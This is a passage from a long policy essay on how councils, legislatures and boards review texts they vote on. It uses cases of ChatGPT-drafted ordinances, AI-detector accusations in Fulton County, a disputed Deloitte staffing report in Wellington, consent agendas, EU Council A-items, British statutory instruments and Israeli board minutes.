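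The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called the law a "dangerous precedent." He accepted that no rule forbade it and worried mostly that other AI-written laws could be more complex and have other kinds of effects. João Bosco Vaz, a councilor from another party, wanted the law revoked because he thought Rosário should have talked to the other councilors first, though he, like Sossmeier, did not object to free water meters.

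### Who could have caught a fault

In Porto Alegre, an office whose job included reviewing drafts caught the only reported fault, which was easy to spot because the text was visibly incomplete. The faults in Kingsland were harder to see. "Heavy industrial" looks like a normal zoning category and $25 a year looks like a normal fee, so a member had to open the zoning code or call the water superintendent to find out that they were wrong. If chatbots keep getting better at producing complete, tidy drafts, more of the remaining faults will presumably be like Kingsland's, and members who read only the packet will miss them.

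If the volunteer's dilemma were the only factor, Kingsland's council would have been more likely to review its ordinance. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance that nobody reads a proposal is about 9% with three voters and 19% with 36. But the example leaves out almost everything that distinguished the two cities, including the drafting office and a trusted manager's long record.

Nobody has found a serious fault in the version of Rosário's bill that passed, so we can't tell from the unanimous vote how many councilors read it. His experiment would have been a good test of whether they were paying attention if he had planted an error in the bill. The only thing his colleagues demonstrably missed was that ChatGPT had written it, which readers can rarely tell.

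The votes did not reveal any of this in either city. Rosário chose to disclose what he had done. In Kingsland, a request to rezone specific land near specific people led residents, an environmental group and the Navy to look at what the city was doing. The planning board helped by publishing its agenda early, which made the request public before the meeting.

A hearing before March 9 would have given residents an earlier chance to look at the ordinance itself, though it's hard to say how many would have come. Before Tovey's request, the ordinance restricted buildings that nobody had yet proposed, and it could easily have passed after a hearing that no residents attended. Someone preparing the hearing might still have noticed the problem with the districts.

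Residents challenged the ordinance that spring without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The reports from April and May don't mention ChatGPT, and Hsieh's article didn't appear until November 25, more than six months after the city proposed suspending the ordinance.

### Whether the author matters

This supports a common objection to the alarm about AI-written laws, which is that a council should judge the text and not its author. A wrong fee costs residents the same amount whoever typed it. Rosário made a similar argument, pointing out that councilors often copy the wording of a similar law from another city and that ChatGPT does much the same thing. Spell's ordinance fits that description almost exactly. If the heavy industrial district did come from DeKalb's draft, then people wrote that text, and it was correct in DeKalb but became an error when it was copied for Kingsland. A person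 copying the draft could have made the same mistake.

This view also makes Rosário's secrecy easier to defend. If his colleagues would have refused the bill only because ChatGPT wrote it, they would have failed to review it just as much as if they had approved it unread, and Porto Alegre's residents would have kept paying to replace stolen meters.

The objection is right that a body has little need to know who wrote a text if it examines the whole text and checks it against outside facts. Most councils don't do this. The Kingsland member who praised the ordinance, for example, didn't know who had written it and thought it looked good based on the text alone, which is how the objection recommends judging it.

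Members who can't check everything can use a text's origin to decide where to look. Suppose a council has 20 items on its agenda. Staff adapted five of them from other places, and each of these has a 20% chance of a local mismatch like the missing district. The other 15 each have a 2% chance, so the agenda contains 1.3 such faults on average. A member who has time to check five items properly will find about 0.3 faults on average if she picks them at random. If she knows which five came from elsewhere and checks those, she will find an average of 1.0, about three times as many. The percentages are invented, but the advantage exists whenever some drafts are riskier than others and members know which.

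It also matters whether someone can answer questions about the text. A councilor who asked "Why 30 days?" would have learned that the sponsor didn't know, which is a good reason to call the water authority before voting. The sponsor of an ordinary draft can usually ask the assistant who wrote the clause. ChatGPT can also supply a reason, and it wrote a rationale for this bill, but a plausible reason isn't evidence that anyone compared 30 days with the time the authority takes.

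Still, a council would learn more from a short account of where a draft's text came from and what someone has checked than from a label saying that AI wrote it. In Kingsland, a note saying that the ordinance was adapted from DeKalb's proposal, and that nobody had compared it with the city's zoning code, would have been more helpful than one that only mentioned ChatGPT. The label also becomes less useful as AI use spreads. If nearly every draft has passed through a chatbot, the label can't help members choose among them, which is a problem for rules that require only disclosure of AI use.

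### What two known cases can't show

Both cases became public through unusual behavior. Rosário wanted the publicity, and Spell handed over his entire chat history when few others did. Hsieh had sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments. Some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching when the article appeared, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. One complete export from more than 120 governments is almost no evidence of how common such ordinances are.

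The selection could also distort the picture of how carefully governments check their drafts, in either direction. Governments that cite legal privilege may be more likely to have lawyers involved in the drafting, in which case Kingsland's drafts would have had less review before reaching the council than most. But an official who knows that nobody checked the drafts has a good reason not to release the chats, and Spell was willing to show his. The records from Everett, where a staff member caught ChatGPT's wrong percentages, also came from requests, so such records don't always reveal a failure.

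Kingsland's ordinances from before November 2023 would be a useful comparison. If earlier ordinances copied from other places named the wrong districts just as often, ChatGPT has only sped up an old habit. If they rarely did, something used to catch such errors, perhaps just the tedious work of retyping another county's rules and looking up each term. Hsieh's export can't be used to check this because it starts after Spell began using ChatGPT.

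## AI-written papers that were challenged

The councils in Kingsland and Porto Alegre did not know that ChatGPT had written the text they voted on. In September 2026, a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, said publicly that AI had written four proposals due at a meeting the next day. That same month, the mayor of Wellington, New Zealand, said the same about a consultants' report that had been public for nine months. The Wellington report contained serious errors, but these were known before the mayor mentioned AI.

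### Four agenda items in Fulton County

Fulton County includes most of Atlanta, and an elected board of commissioners governs it. On Tuesday, September 15, Commissioner Dana Barrett sent out a release saying that AI tools had drafted all or part of four items on the next day's agenda. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) lists them:

- revisions to the county's code of ethics, from Commissioner Bob Ellis
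- an ordinance on food resilience, from Commissioner Marvin Arrington Jr.
- a policy on public comment, also from Arrington
- an ordinance to dissolve the county's ethics board and change its ethics procedure, also from Arrington

Barrett had run each proposal through GPTZero, a tool that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. She said writing legislation with AI is "not just lazy, it's dangerous," and thought it especially bad for ethics rules. According to the headline of *Should officials use AI to write laws?* (DiRienzo, 2026), one commissioner wanted rules on the practice.

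Arrington replied in his own release that the detector is itself built with AI and that Barrett's accusation "mistakes a software-generated probability for proof." He also accused her of trying to divert attention from the legislation's substance.

At Wednesday's meeting the commissioners mostly kept to policy, with a few remarks about AI, according to WSB-TV. Arrington briefly brought up the quarrel while the board was discussing jail diversion programs. It is unclear how the four items fared or whether the accusation lost any of them votes.

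Arrington had a point about the substance. In the statement WSB-TV quotes, Barrett objects to the use of AI to write laws but doesn't identify a bad clause. If she had found, for example, that the new ethics code let officials approve their own gifts, she would have had a stronger case and wouldn't have needed GPTZero.

Barrett's main argument, that "voters did not elect AI to represent them," would apply even to a flawless draft. An ethics code has to define who investigates a complaint and what counts as a conflict of interest, and the commissioners are among the people it binds. Her complaint is fair if a chatbot settled those questions and the sponsor never thought about them. But if the sponsor made the choices and a chatbot put them into legal language, it did roughly what a county attorney does. A detector can't distinguish the two cases because it analyzes only the wording.

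There is other evidence about one of the four items. The Atlanta newspaper AJC reported that Arrington had proposed at an earlier meeting to replace the ethics board with a group of hearing officers, order an outside review of it, and cancel everything it had done since the start of 2014. The commissioners rejected all three resolutions by 4 votes to 2, which the paper described as one more failure in a long campaign. So the idea of dissolving the board was Arrington's own, even if AI wrote the September ordinance. His colleagues also had good reason to read the new version closely, even without a detector's result.

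### What a detector's result is worth

Arrington's remark about probability and proof is correct, but a member deciding what to read only needs to know whether a flagged item is more likely than the others to have a fault. That depends on how often the detector is right about who wrote a text, and on whether AI-written texts are more likely to have faults.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written texts and 5% of human-written ones. (These rates are invented and are not estimates of GPTZero's accuracy.) If AI wrote four of the 40 items on a board's agenda, the detector flags on average 3.6 of those four and 1.8 of the other 36, so people wrote a third of the flagged items. If AI had written 20 of the 40, the detector would flag on average 18 of them and one human text, so an accusation based on a flag would be right about 95% of the time.

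The same score can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how common AI drafting is in that building. A commissioner would want to know how common it is before accusing two colleagues by name, but she usually can't find out.

Suppose that 10% of AI-written items have a serious fault and 5% of the others do. If four items on the agenda are AI-written, the flagged items contain 0.45 serious faults on average, compared with about 0.30 in the same number of items picked at random. The member therefore finds about 50% more faults by starting with the flagged items, which is worth a few minutes with a detector. Still, more than 90% of the flagged items have no serious fault.

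If the human-written drafts are the worse ones, a reviewer who relies on an AI detector will scrutinize the wrong part of the agenda. This could easily happen in a county with careful AI users and a hurried legal department. Nobody has published fault rates for AI-written and human-written ordinances from the same government.

Detectors may also produce more false alarms on legal drafting than on essays or news articles. Many of them treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and ordinances consist largely of stock phrases that lawyers deliberately copy from one another. An accusation of "partial" AI drafting is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that a chatbot invented the penalties or that it only corrected the punctuation.

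A low AI-detector score can also do harm if members take it as reassurance that a text is accurate. Kingsland's nonexistent zoning district would still have been an error if the text had passed every detector.

### The Wellington staffing report

Wellington's dispute concerned a number. In November 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reported that the city council employed 330 more staff than it needed. The report, called *Future Fit Pōneke* after a Māori name for the city, cost NZ$435,000. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) describes four problems that have since emerged:

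- Deloitte double-counted current employees with vacant roles.
- It relied on three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes.
- It counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and so overstated the council's staffing costs by $21.5 million.
- It assumed that any role with "project" in its title duplicated another job.

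The first two came out in the press. The other two appeared in a paper for a council meeting in late August 2026. The paper called the assumptions behind the 330 figure "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate number, though 284 does not account for other assumptions that may also be wrong.

The corrections made so far therefore lower the supposed surplus by 14%. An error of that size is serious in a report about people's jobs, but someone who believed in November that the council was overstaffed could still believe it after reading the paper.

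The $21.5 million is an error in the figure for what the council already spends, not money that it would fail to save. An employee who works half-time in a job with a full-time salary of $80,000 costs $40,000, but Deloitte's method would have counted $80,000. NEWS WIRE's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026), which carries a note that AI wrote it, reports that Deloitte described the 330 jobs as 18.5% of the workforce and expected an average saving of $33.9 million from cutting them. At the same cost per job, the whole workforce would cost about $183 million, so the error amounts to more than a tenth of the wage bill.

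The council pays those wages, so its own accounts had the right total. Anyone with access to them could have compared the two totals in November and seen that the report's was far too high, without knowing anything about Deloitte's method. An outsider would have found that much harder. Council staff were best placed to find the error, and they probably did so in the August paper, nine months later.

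The council had an early warning. When the report came out, Duane Leo, national secretary of the Public Service Association, the union for council workers, called it "fundamentally flawed." According to NEWS WIRE, he said its fine print contained instructions to validate the assumptions and not to rely on them for decisions. He also complained that Deloitte compared the council with others without accounting for services that many of them don't provide, such as social housing. The council couldn't simply take Leo's word for it, because a union whose members may lose their jobs will criticize almost any report of this kind, but it could have read the fine print. Council members might easily assume that someone has already checked an expensive consultants' report, but this one apparently came with a warning that it still needed checking.

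### What the mayor said about AI

On September 1, the week after the council paper, Mayor Andrew Little told the radio station Newstalk ZB that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI," without saying how much or which parts. He thought the report was right that the council's contract management was a "disaster" and called the rest a waste of time. When a reporter asked for more, Little's office pointed to the council paper, which RNZ says sets out further errors. The report's arithmetic errors are a good reason to distrust it, but they don't show that AI wrote it.

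Deloitte had already said that it uses "AI-enabled tools where appropriate" and that a human must sign off on the analysis and conclusions. It stood by the report. Its statement about AI use is consistent with Little's claim, but also with AI having only tidied the report's prose.

The four errors are established, but they don't show whether AI played a role. People have long double-counted jobs and treated part-time staff as full-time, and an AI system working from the wrong column could do the same. The evidence Little gave on the radio doesn't establish AI's role either, though he may have had better evidence.

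The distinction soon got lost. On September 7 the council announced cuts that would remove a net 47 jobs. The Public Service Association's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026) complained that in the same year the council had paid for "an AI-penned report that was based on incorrect and outdated information." The claim that AI wrote the report rests on a radio interview, and the claim that its information was incorrect and outdated rests on the council's own paper. The union said the council made the cuts for budget reasons, so they don't show that anyone acted on the figure of 330.

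### Faults that outsiders can look up

Deloitte had already faced a clearer case in Australia. NEWS WIRE reports that in October 2025 it refunded more than A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid for a report on welfare compliance. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited academic papers that didn't exist. A corrected version disclosed the use of generative AI.

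Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a cited court judgment or journal article exists. The check doesn't require access to private records such as payroll, and the result is hard to dispute. Invented sources are also much better evidence of AI use than a detector's score, because people seldom make up a whole set of plausible references by accident. Looking up the references can therefore confirm a reader's suspicion that a chatbot was used, or raise that suspicion for the first time.

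AI errors are probably more likely to become known when outsiders can check for them. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers five occasions on which AI errors embarrassed governments, and the faults in its title are the easiest for outsiders to find. Errors like the one in Wellington's wage bill may be just as common in AI-written papers, but only someone with the right internal records can see them. A member who checks the references and finds them all in order still knows little about whether the arithmetic is right.

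AI-generated pictures are even easier to challenge. In June 2026, a member of Atlanta's city council noticed odd images on the city's official social media pages, with strange body parts and smiling teenagers who don't exist. The city said one image, of teenagers at a skating rink, was AI-generated. *‘AI slop’ resolution seeks to reel in city’s use of artificial intelligence* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that the council then passed a resolution to rein in the use of AI in the city's public communications. In this case it made sense to argue about how the city had produced the images, because a realistic picture of city life misleads people if the teenagers in it were never there.

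### From suspicion to a check

Accusing someone of using AI takes little work, because a detector can check a document in a minute and its result seems to discredit the whole text. Finding the $21.5 million meant comparing Deloitte's figures with the council's and working out why they differed. An opponent who wants to stop a proposal at tomorrow's meeting will be tempted to run a detector instead.

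Opponents are still useful. The union objected to the Wellington report on the day it appeared, and residents worried about a data center challenged the ordinance in Kingsland. But an opponent needs only enough material to win the argument and may well stop looking once she has it, so the board still has to find out whether the text is sound.

A council could ask the sponsor for a note on where the text came from and what someone has checked, which Kingsland's council lacked. Nobody would have to prove authorship first. Barrett's release left less than a day for this, so the practical step in Fulton would have been to postpone the four items until the next meeting. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to a revision of the ethics code, but it could matter more for an urgent item. A member could also abuse the tactic by raising doubts about everything she dislikes.

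Asking in private first would also lead sponsors to expect an ordinary question and make them more likely to admit that ChatGPT wrote the penalties and that the county attorney hasn't seen them yet. If colleagues treat AI use as a disgrace, the next sponsor who uses a chatbot has a good reason to keep quiet, as Rosário did in Porto Alegre, and the board loses its easiest way of finding out what still needs checking.

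The same approach would work on Deloitte's assurance that a human signs off its findings. If the firm followed this rule, someone approved a wage bill that counted part-time staff at full-time pay. The council could ask which figures that person checked and what they checked them against.

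## Consent agendas and other ways to pass items without debate

A council can ask who checked a figure only if it discusses the item, and many items are never discussed. Councils pass many small decisions together on a consent agenda, also called a consent calendar. The Council of the European Union and the British Parliament have their own procedures for making law without discussion, and researchers have measured how often they use them.

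### How an item gets on and off the list

MRSC's *Understanding the Consent Agenda in Local Government Meetings*, a guide from a nonprofit that serves local governments in Washington State, describes the usual steps:

1. Whoever normally prepares the agenda, such as the clerk or the chair, decides which items are routine and lists them. Typical ones are minutes, contract renewals, permits and payroll.
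2. Members receive the list and the supporting documents well before the meeting. MRSC recommends publishing both at least a week ahead.
3. At the meeting, the chair asks whether anyone wants to remove an item. Any member can do so for any reason, normally without a vote. This is called pulling the item.
4. The members pass everything that remains in a single vote. They discuss the pulled items separately, either right away or later in the meeting.

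A member who wants to vote against one item on a consent agenda has to pull it first, so the remaining items should pass unanimously. The *Consent Agenda* rule of Pierce County, Washington, makes this explicit by requiring a unanimous roll call. Because the procedure depends on unanimity, a unanimous vote doesn't show whether anyone read the documents.

Councils differ more in what has to happen before an item reaches the list. In Pierce County, a rules committee chooses the items, which must be "non-controversial," but the rule doesn't require anyone to examine them first. The City of St. Louis' *Consent Votes* describes a stricter procedure, in which a bill qualifies only after the appropriate committee reviews it and recommends passing it. Oakland requires a unanimous recommendation from a committee that deals with the subject. Its Rules Committee must also judge that the item is uncontroversial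 and that the public has little interest in it.

In St. Louis and Oakland, the single vote therefore follows an earlier review, at least formally, though a committee can also recommend a bill unanimously without reading it. In Pierce County, staff may or may not have done careful work on the items before the same kind of vote.

Lack of controversy is a poor sign that an item has been checked. An item becomes controversial when people notice something they dislike, so a fault nobody has noticed doesn't keep it off the consent agenda. Kingsland's $25 water fee, which was wrongly annual, would have qualified easily. MRSC also recommends keeping some matters off the consent agenda, including the annual budget, audit reports and major policy decisions. A clerk can apply that rule without guessing whether anyone will object.

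Any member can pull an item from a consent agenda, but someone has to read the list first. Jeremy Walsh, who edits the Pleasanton Weekly in California, needed two hours to read the staff reports for the 19 items on the city council's consent calendar of April 19, 2022. The items included the new city manager's employment contract, an extension of the local drought emergency and a contract worth almost $1 million for a water system plan.

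Seventeen of the 19 items passed together. Staff postponed another, a contract worth up to $800,000 with a law firm, to give council members more information. A former city manager had recently become head of one of the firm's divisions, but the interim city manager told Walsh that this had nothing to do with the delay. The council separately discussed and rejected the remaining item, an extra $156,000 for a station where residents could collect recycled water.

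The council rejected the only item it took off the list and decided separately, which shows that the list can contain items that members will reject once they discuss them. One evening is a tiny sample, though, and somebody presumably had doubts about the water station beforehand, so the result doesn't mean that the council would have rejected the other 17 if it had discussed them too.

### A land swap on the consent calendar

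The city of Davis, California, put a far bigger decision on its consent calendar in 2013. The council had earlier approved a conservation easement, which restricts development, for the Mace 391 property. The new proposal was to protect a different property and turn Mace 391 into a business park. Davis Vanguard's *Monday Morning Thoughts*, by the site's editor, David Greenwald, calls the proposal "completely inappropriate" for a consent item because it reversed a policy that had gone through a lengthy public process.

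The proposal eventually got a full staff report and a public discussion. By then, Greenwald writes, residents distrusted the process so much that the proposal had little chance. If he is right, its supporters lost because they tried to save time.

Six years later, some residents made the same complaint about two smaller contracts, one to study another planned development's effect on the city's finances and one to update the development's environmental report. Councilmember Will Arnold replied that more study would give the public more information. Greenwald agreed with Arnold this time, since the studies didn't commit the council to anything and the developer was paying for them.

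A commenter on Greenwald's article objected that environmental reports can be updated in more or less depth, and that the consultants' contract already specified which kind of update the city would get. If the council approved the contract without discussion, it would be accepting the consultants' choice about how much it would later know. This objection is a good one and applies to many contracts that look procedural. Greenwald's distinction between a study and a policy is a sensible first way to sort items, but somebody still has to check what decisions the contract for a study contains.

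### How often councils are unanimous

Local news organizations have found that most council votes in three cities were unanimous. In Raleigh, North Carolina, 95 of the 1,047 votes since January 2014 were divided, or about 9%, according to The Raleigh Commons' *Dissent Rare Among Council Votes, Analysis Shows*. In Bloomington, Indiana, where all nine council members were Democrats, 251 of 343 roll calls (73%) in the two years up to late 2019 were unanimous, according to B Square Bulletin's *What 2 years worth of roll call votes confirm*. In Boulder, Colorado, more than 70% of 122 votes in the 2023–25 term were unanimous, according to Boulder Reporting Lab.

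Unanimous votes are common even when members are rivals. Axios' *How the Minneapolis City Council voted* (2025) describes two voting blocs that emerge on important questions, yet the vast majority of that council's votes were unanimous.

The cities' percentages aren't directly comparable, because they depend heavily on what counts as a vote. Suppose a council passes 20 items on its consent agenda, then votes separately on five others and splits on one of them. If each item counts as a vote, 24 of 25 were unanimous, or 96%. If the consent agenda counts as one vote, five of six were unanimous, or 83%. The percentages also depend on the mix of business. Most of Raleigh's votes were on procedural matters such as contract awards and board appointments, where a vote against would have served little purpose.

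A unanimous vote can be a denial. *Dallas / City Council*, a data project covering 2024 to 2026, reports that when the Dallas council denies an application, the vote is usually unanimous because the motion is to deny it.

### Chicago's divided votes

The Chicago City Council bundles items in what the Chicago City Clerk's *Journals of the Proceedings* calls an omnibus vote. Near the end of the meeting, the council takes one roll call, and the result applies to every item that members haven't already voted on in some other way. Items are therefore included by default, whereas elsewhere someone has to put them on the consent agenda.

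*Rahm Emanuel's Rubber Stamp City Council* (Buyuker, Mouritsen and Simpson, 2014) covered Emanuel's first three and a half years as mayor of Chicago. *Chicago's Evolving City Council* (Simpson, Ponicki and colleagues, 2017) found 67 divided roll calls between June 2015 and March 2017. Even in those, members sided with the mayor 88% of the time on average. A University of Illinois at Chicago report (2021) found that neither Emanuel nor his successor, Lori Lightfoot, had lost a council vote on anything they introduced or championed.

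Open disagreement has since become more common. Rossi and Gradel (2024) report in *Mayor Brandon Johnson's First Year* that divided votes rose from as few as 9 a year under Richard M. Daley to a peak of 58 under Lightfoot, with 51 in Johnson's first year. At most four members opposed the mayor in 22 of those 51.

Johnson lost only one vote that year, when the council voted 26 to 22 against paying $2 million to settle a lawsuit over a man whom a police officer had killed in 2014. In December 2023 it approved the same payment by 31 to 18. The finance chair said the city wasn't confident it would win before a jury. The first vote delayed the settlement and evidently led members to weigh the cost of a trial, so it's a sign of real review even though the sum didn't change.

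Another police settlement shows how a mayor can go years without losing a council vote. Near the end of Lightfoot's term, the finance committee chair took the settlement off the agenda at the last minute, fearing that the council would reject it. After an election changed the council's membership, the settlement passed under Johnson with 15 votes against. The voting record doesn't include such withdrawals, so it makes the council look more compliant than it is.

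### California's missing "no" votes

CalMatters (2024), a news organization covering California politics, examined more than a million votes that the state's sitting legislators had cast since 2017. Democrats, who hold large majorities in both chambers, voted "no" less than 1% of the time, while Republicans did so 21% of the time. One Democrat, Mike Fong, had voted more than 6,000 times without ever voting "no."

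Members who oppose a bill often don't vote. This has the same effect as voting against it, because a bill needs a majority of "yes" votes, but it annoys the sponsor less. Bill Essayli, a Republican member, said, "Not voting is a polite 'no.'" The average Democrat had no recorded vote 4.5% of the time, although that figure also includes absences. In 2023, at least 15 bills died because too few members voted. One of them, a bill to increase penalties for child sex trafficking, came back after public outrage and became law.

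Members have reason to be careful about voting no. Democratic leaders briefly removed Jasmeet Bains from a committee after she cast the only Democratic vote against a bill of the governor's on gasoline prices. Mike Gatto, a former member, thinks this reluctance to object lets bad bills through. When a strange proposal becomes law, he told CalMatters, it's because very few people stood up and said, "This is bunk." A member who spots a fault may therefore keep quiet. The volunteer's dilemma doesn't capture this, because in it a reader who finds a fault always speaks up.

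The pattern has persisted. CalMatters (2026) calculated that since 2023, current members have gone against the majority of their party less than 1% of the time on average. Greg Wallis, who represents one of the state's few competitive districts, did so most often, at 8% of the time.

Most bills don't become law, even though legislators rarely vote "no." According to the Santa Barbara Independent, which used CalMatters' data, members introduce nearly 5,000 bills in each two-year session. In the session that ended in 2024, 2,252 reached the governor. Authors withdrew 364, and 27 died because a majority didn't vote. The governor vetoed 189, more than seven times as many as the legislature voted down.

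California's legislature is therefore highly selective before the final vote, but it's hard to tell what it selects for. CalMatters' *What did California lawmakers talk about this year?* reports that members barely discuss most bills in public and that action often follows secret negotiations with lobbyists. Those negotiations could expose a faulty definition, since a lobbyist whose client it would hurt will probably notice it. But they could easily miss a fault that harms only people without a lobbyist.

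### EU laws that ministers adopt without discussion

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states decide on EU law, has a more elaborate version of the consent agenda, which Häge (2008) describes in *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?* A working party of national officials and experts first reviews each law the European Commission proposes. If they agree completely, the proposal goes onto the ministers' agenda as an "A item," and ministers adopt all A items together at the start of the meeting. If the officials disagree, a committee of senior diplomats tries to settle the matter. Ministers discuss only what the committee can't resolve, as "B items."

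The Council of the European Union can approve "A items" without debate. Under its *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), any member or the Commission can have an A item withdrawn, unless the Council decides otherwise. The ministers who approve an A item may know nothing about its subject. Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues explain in *EU Council Monitor* that finance ministers can legally adopt a decision on agriculture if nobody needs to debate it.

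Textbooks used to repeat that ministers made only 10–15% of the Council's decisions, a figure that came from hearsay. Häge traced 180 laws from 2003 through the Council's documents and found considerably more involvement:

| Level | Settled the law | Highest level that discussed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministers | 35% | 48% |
| Senior committees | 22% | 21% |
| Working parties | 43% | 31% |

Ministers thus left 65% of the laws for officials to settle, and never discussed about half of them. After ministers agree on a law, lawyers and linguists finish the text, and the ministers then adopt it at a later meeting as an A item. They settled and formally adopted a law at the same meeting in only four of the 180 cases. Someone who looked only at the final votes would therefore conclude that 98% of the laws passed without discussion, although ministers had discussed nearly half of them earlier.

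Ministers delegated more in policy areas with more laws. Across eight areas, each additional law went with a drop of 1.4 percentage points in the share that ministers settled themselves. Eight areas are too few for much confidence, but the direction fits Aghion and Tirole's account of an overloaded superior. In an earlier paper, *Committee decision-making in the Council*, Häge (2007) found that officials tend to settle the less prominent and more complex proposals. This is somewhat reassuring about democratic control, but it also means that ministers are least likely to look at the laws in which a technical mistake would be hardest to see.

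Ministers seem more likely to decide matters themselves when a strong outside critic is involved. *Politicising Council Decision-making* (Häge, 2011) analyzed 6,079 legislative proposals from 1980 to 2007. The share that ministers decided ranged from 6% in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and declined after the early 1990s. Ministers were about twice as likely to decide a proposal themselves when the European Parliament had real power over it as when the Parliament could only give advice. This difference remained after Häge controlled for year and policy area.

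Häge's explanation is that officials want to avoid blame. If a parliament is publicly arguing about a law, an official who quietly settles it the wrong way is more likely to be found out, so the official passes it up to the minister. The data can't prove this motive, but the explanation suggests that a city council's staff will leave fewer doubtful items on the consent agenda if they expect outsiders to read it.

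Häge also expected the effect to weaken if the Parliament and the Council negotiated in private, which has become normal. In these talks, called trilogues, representatives of both bodies and the Commission agree on a text before the formal votes. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that 86% of proposals passed at first reading in 2019–2024, and 89% in the five years before.

### British rules that take effect unless Parliament objects

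In Britain, many rules don't need a vote. Acts of Parliament often let ministers fill in the details through statutory instruments, which have the force of law. Under the most common procedure, called "made negative," the minister signs the instrument and then presents it to Parliament. It stays in force unless either House cancels it within 40 days.

The Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, has counted how often members of Parliament (MPs) object. Ministers presented 904 of these instruments in the 2019–2021 session, 65% of the total (Vangimalla and West, 2022, *Living on a prayer (motion)*). MPs tabled motions against 13 (Fox and Fowler, 2021, *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*). The House of Commons debated eight, five of them only after the 40 days had run out. So MPs challenged 1.4% of the instruments and debated 0.3% in time to cancel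 them under the normal procedure.

The Commons has rejected six such instruments since 1946, most recently in 1979. Between 1950 and 2016, the two Houses of Parliament rejected a total of 17 of about 170,000 statutory instruments of all kinds, or one in 10,000. Mitchell, in *The dangers of delegated legislation*, takes this figure from a lecture by Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales.

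Many instruments are technical and don't need debate. But ministers have also used the procedure for coronavirus travel restrictions and for changes to welfare and planning rules. The Hansard Society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* describes two contentious instruments that MPs hadn't debated by the deadline. One blocked a Scottish law on gender recognition.

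MPs have much more trouble forcing a discussion than a council member in St. Louis, who only has to object. The government controls most of the time in the Commons, so it decides whether and when to debate its own instruments. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, tabled motions against eleven instruments in that session and got no debate on four of them. An ordinary MP has even less chance. Sitting on a statutory instrument committee is also unattractive work, which Angela Eagle, a Labour MP, called "pretty bloody boring" (Hansard Society, 2021).

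In Britain, government lawyers draft or check the instruments, and a joint committee of both Houses looks for legal and drafting faults but doesn't judge whether the policy is wise. Each instrument still comes from one department, whose own minister signs it. By the time a law becomes an A item in Brussels, officials from every member state have had a chance to object on behalf of governments with different interests. An A item therefore gives a minister better grounds for trust than an unopposed instrument gives an MP, even though neither has read the text.

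### Whether bundling frees time for harder decisions

Defenders of consent agendas argue that they leave more time for matters that need discussion. Pleasanton's council, for example, passed 17 items together, and spending ten minutes on each would have made its meeting almost three hours longer. But members can also use the time they save to end the meeting earlier.

*Dallas / City Council* reports that about four-fifths of the council's items pass on the consent agenda. The council spends about half its time in chambers on the rest, which the project treats as pulled items, though they presumably include some zoning hearings that were never on the consent agenda. An item that draws four or more "no" votes takes about ten times as long as a unanimous one, so members do concentrate on disputes when they have them.

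However, unanimous items outnumber contested ones 37 to 1. Even if each contested item took ten times as long, contested items would fill only about a fifth of the debate time (10 / 47). Most of the time that bundling saves in Dallas therefore seems to go to items that members end up agreeing on. Some of that time is surely well spent, because residents speak at the hearings and a long discussion may be the reason everyone agrees. But a council that wanted more time for real disputes could still look for it in these unanimous items.

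The British figures support the defence more directly. The Commons debates a made negative instrument only if someone asks for it, and the median debate lasted 70 minutes. Instruments that Parliament must approve are debated by default, and their median debate lasted 20 minutes. Of those debates, 37 took ten minutes or less. Vangimalla and West conclude that members probably scrutinize more seriously when they have chosen the subject.

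That seems right, although the comparison exaggerates the effect. The eight instruments that got a debate were among the most disputed of more than 900, while the compulsory debates covered dull and important instruments alike. The short debates are still good evidence that requiring a discussion doesn't ensure anyone examines the text.

None of these figures measures how many faults the bundled items contain. A council could find out by drawing one consent item at random at each meeting and having someone check it thoroughly against outside records. If it met twice a month and 5% of its consent items had a serious fault, it would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one within a year. Staff preparing the list wouldn't know which item the council would draw, so they would have a reason to check every item, including any that a chatbot wrote.

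## What the minutes and votes of company boards show

Company boards agree at least as often as councils do, but they usually meet in private, so outsiders seldom see the papers or the votes. However, eleven Israeli companies gave researchers their confidential minutes, Chinese listed companies must publish dissenting votes by their independent directors, and a lawsuit in Delaware produced a detailed account of a two-hour board meeting.

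### A year of minutes from eleven companies

*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) examines companies that are wholly or about half owned by the Israeli government. The law requires these companies to operate like ordinary businesses. Ministers appoint the directors, who earn between $185 and $350 per meeting. The chief executive attends nearly every board meeting but isn't a director and can't vote.

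The minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and record what everyone said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv read all 4,758 pages and coded 2,459 issues by hand. For each issue, she noted whether the board made a decision or only heard an update, whether it had more than one option, whether it asked for more information, whether it took an initiative by changing the proposal or shaping what to do, and how the directors voted.

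| What the board did | How often |
| --- | --- |
| Had two or more options to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| Departed at least partly from the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| Split its vote | 3.3% of decisions |
| Asked for more information or an update | 8% of issues |
| Took an initiative | 8.1% of issues |
| Asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once | 63% of meetings |

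The rate of disagreement with the chief executive was 2.5% (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013). The abstract of the paper's 2011 version mistakenly gives 3.3%, which is the rate of split votes.

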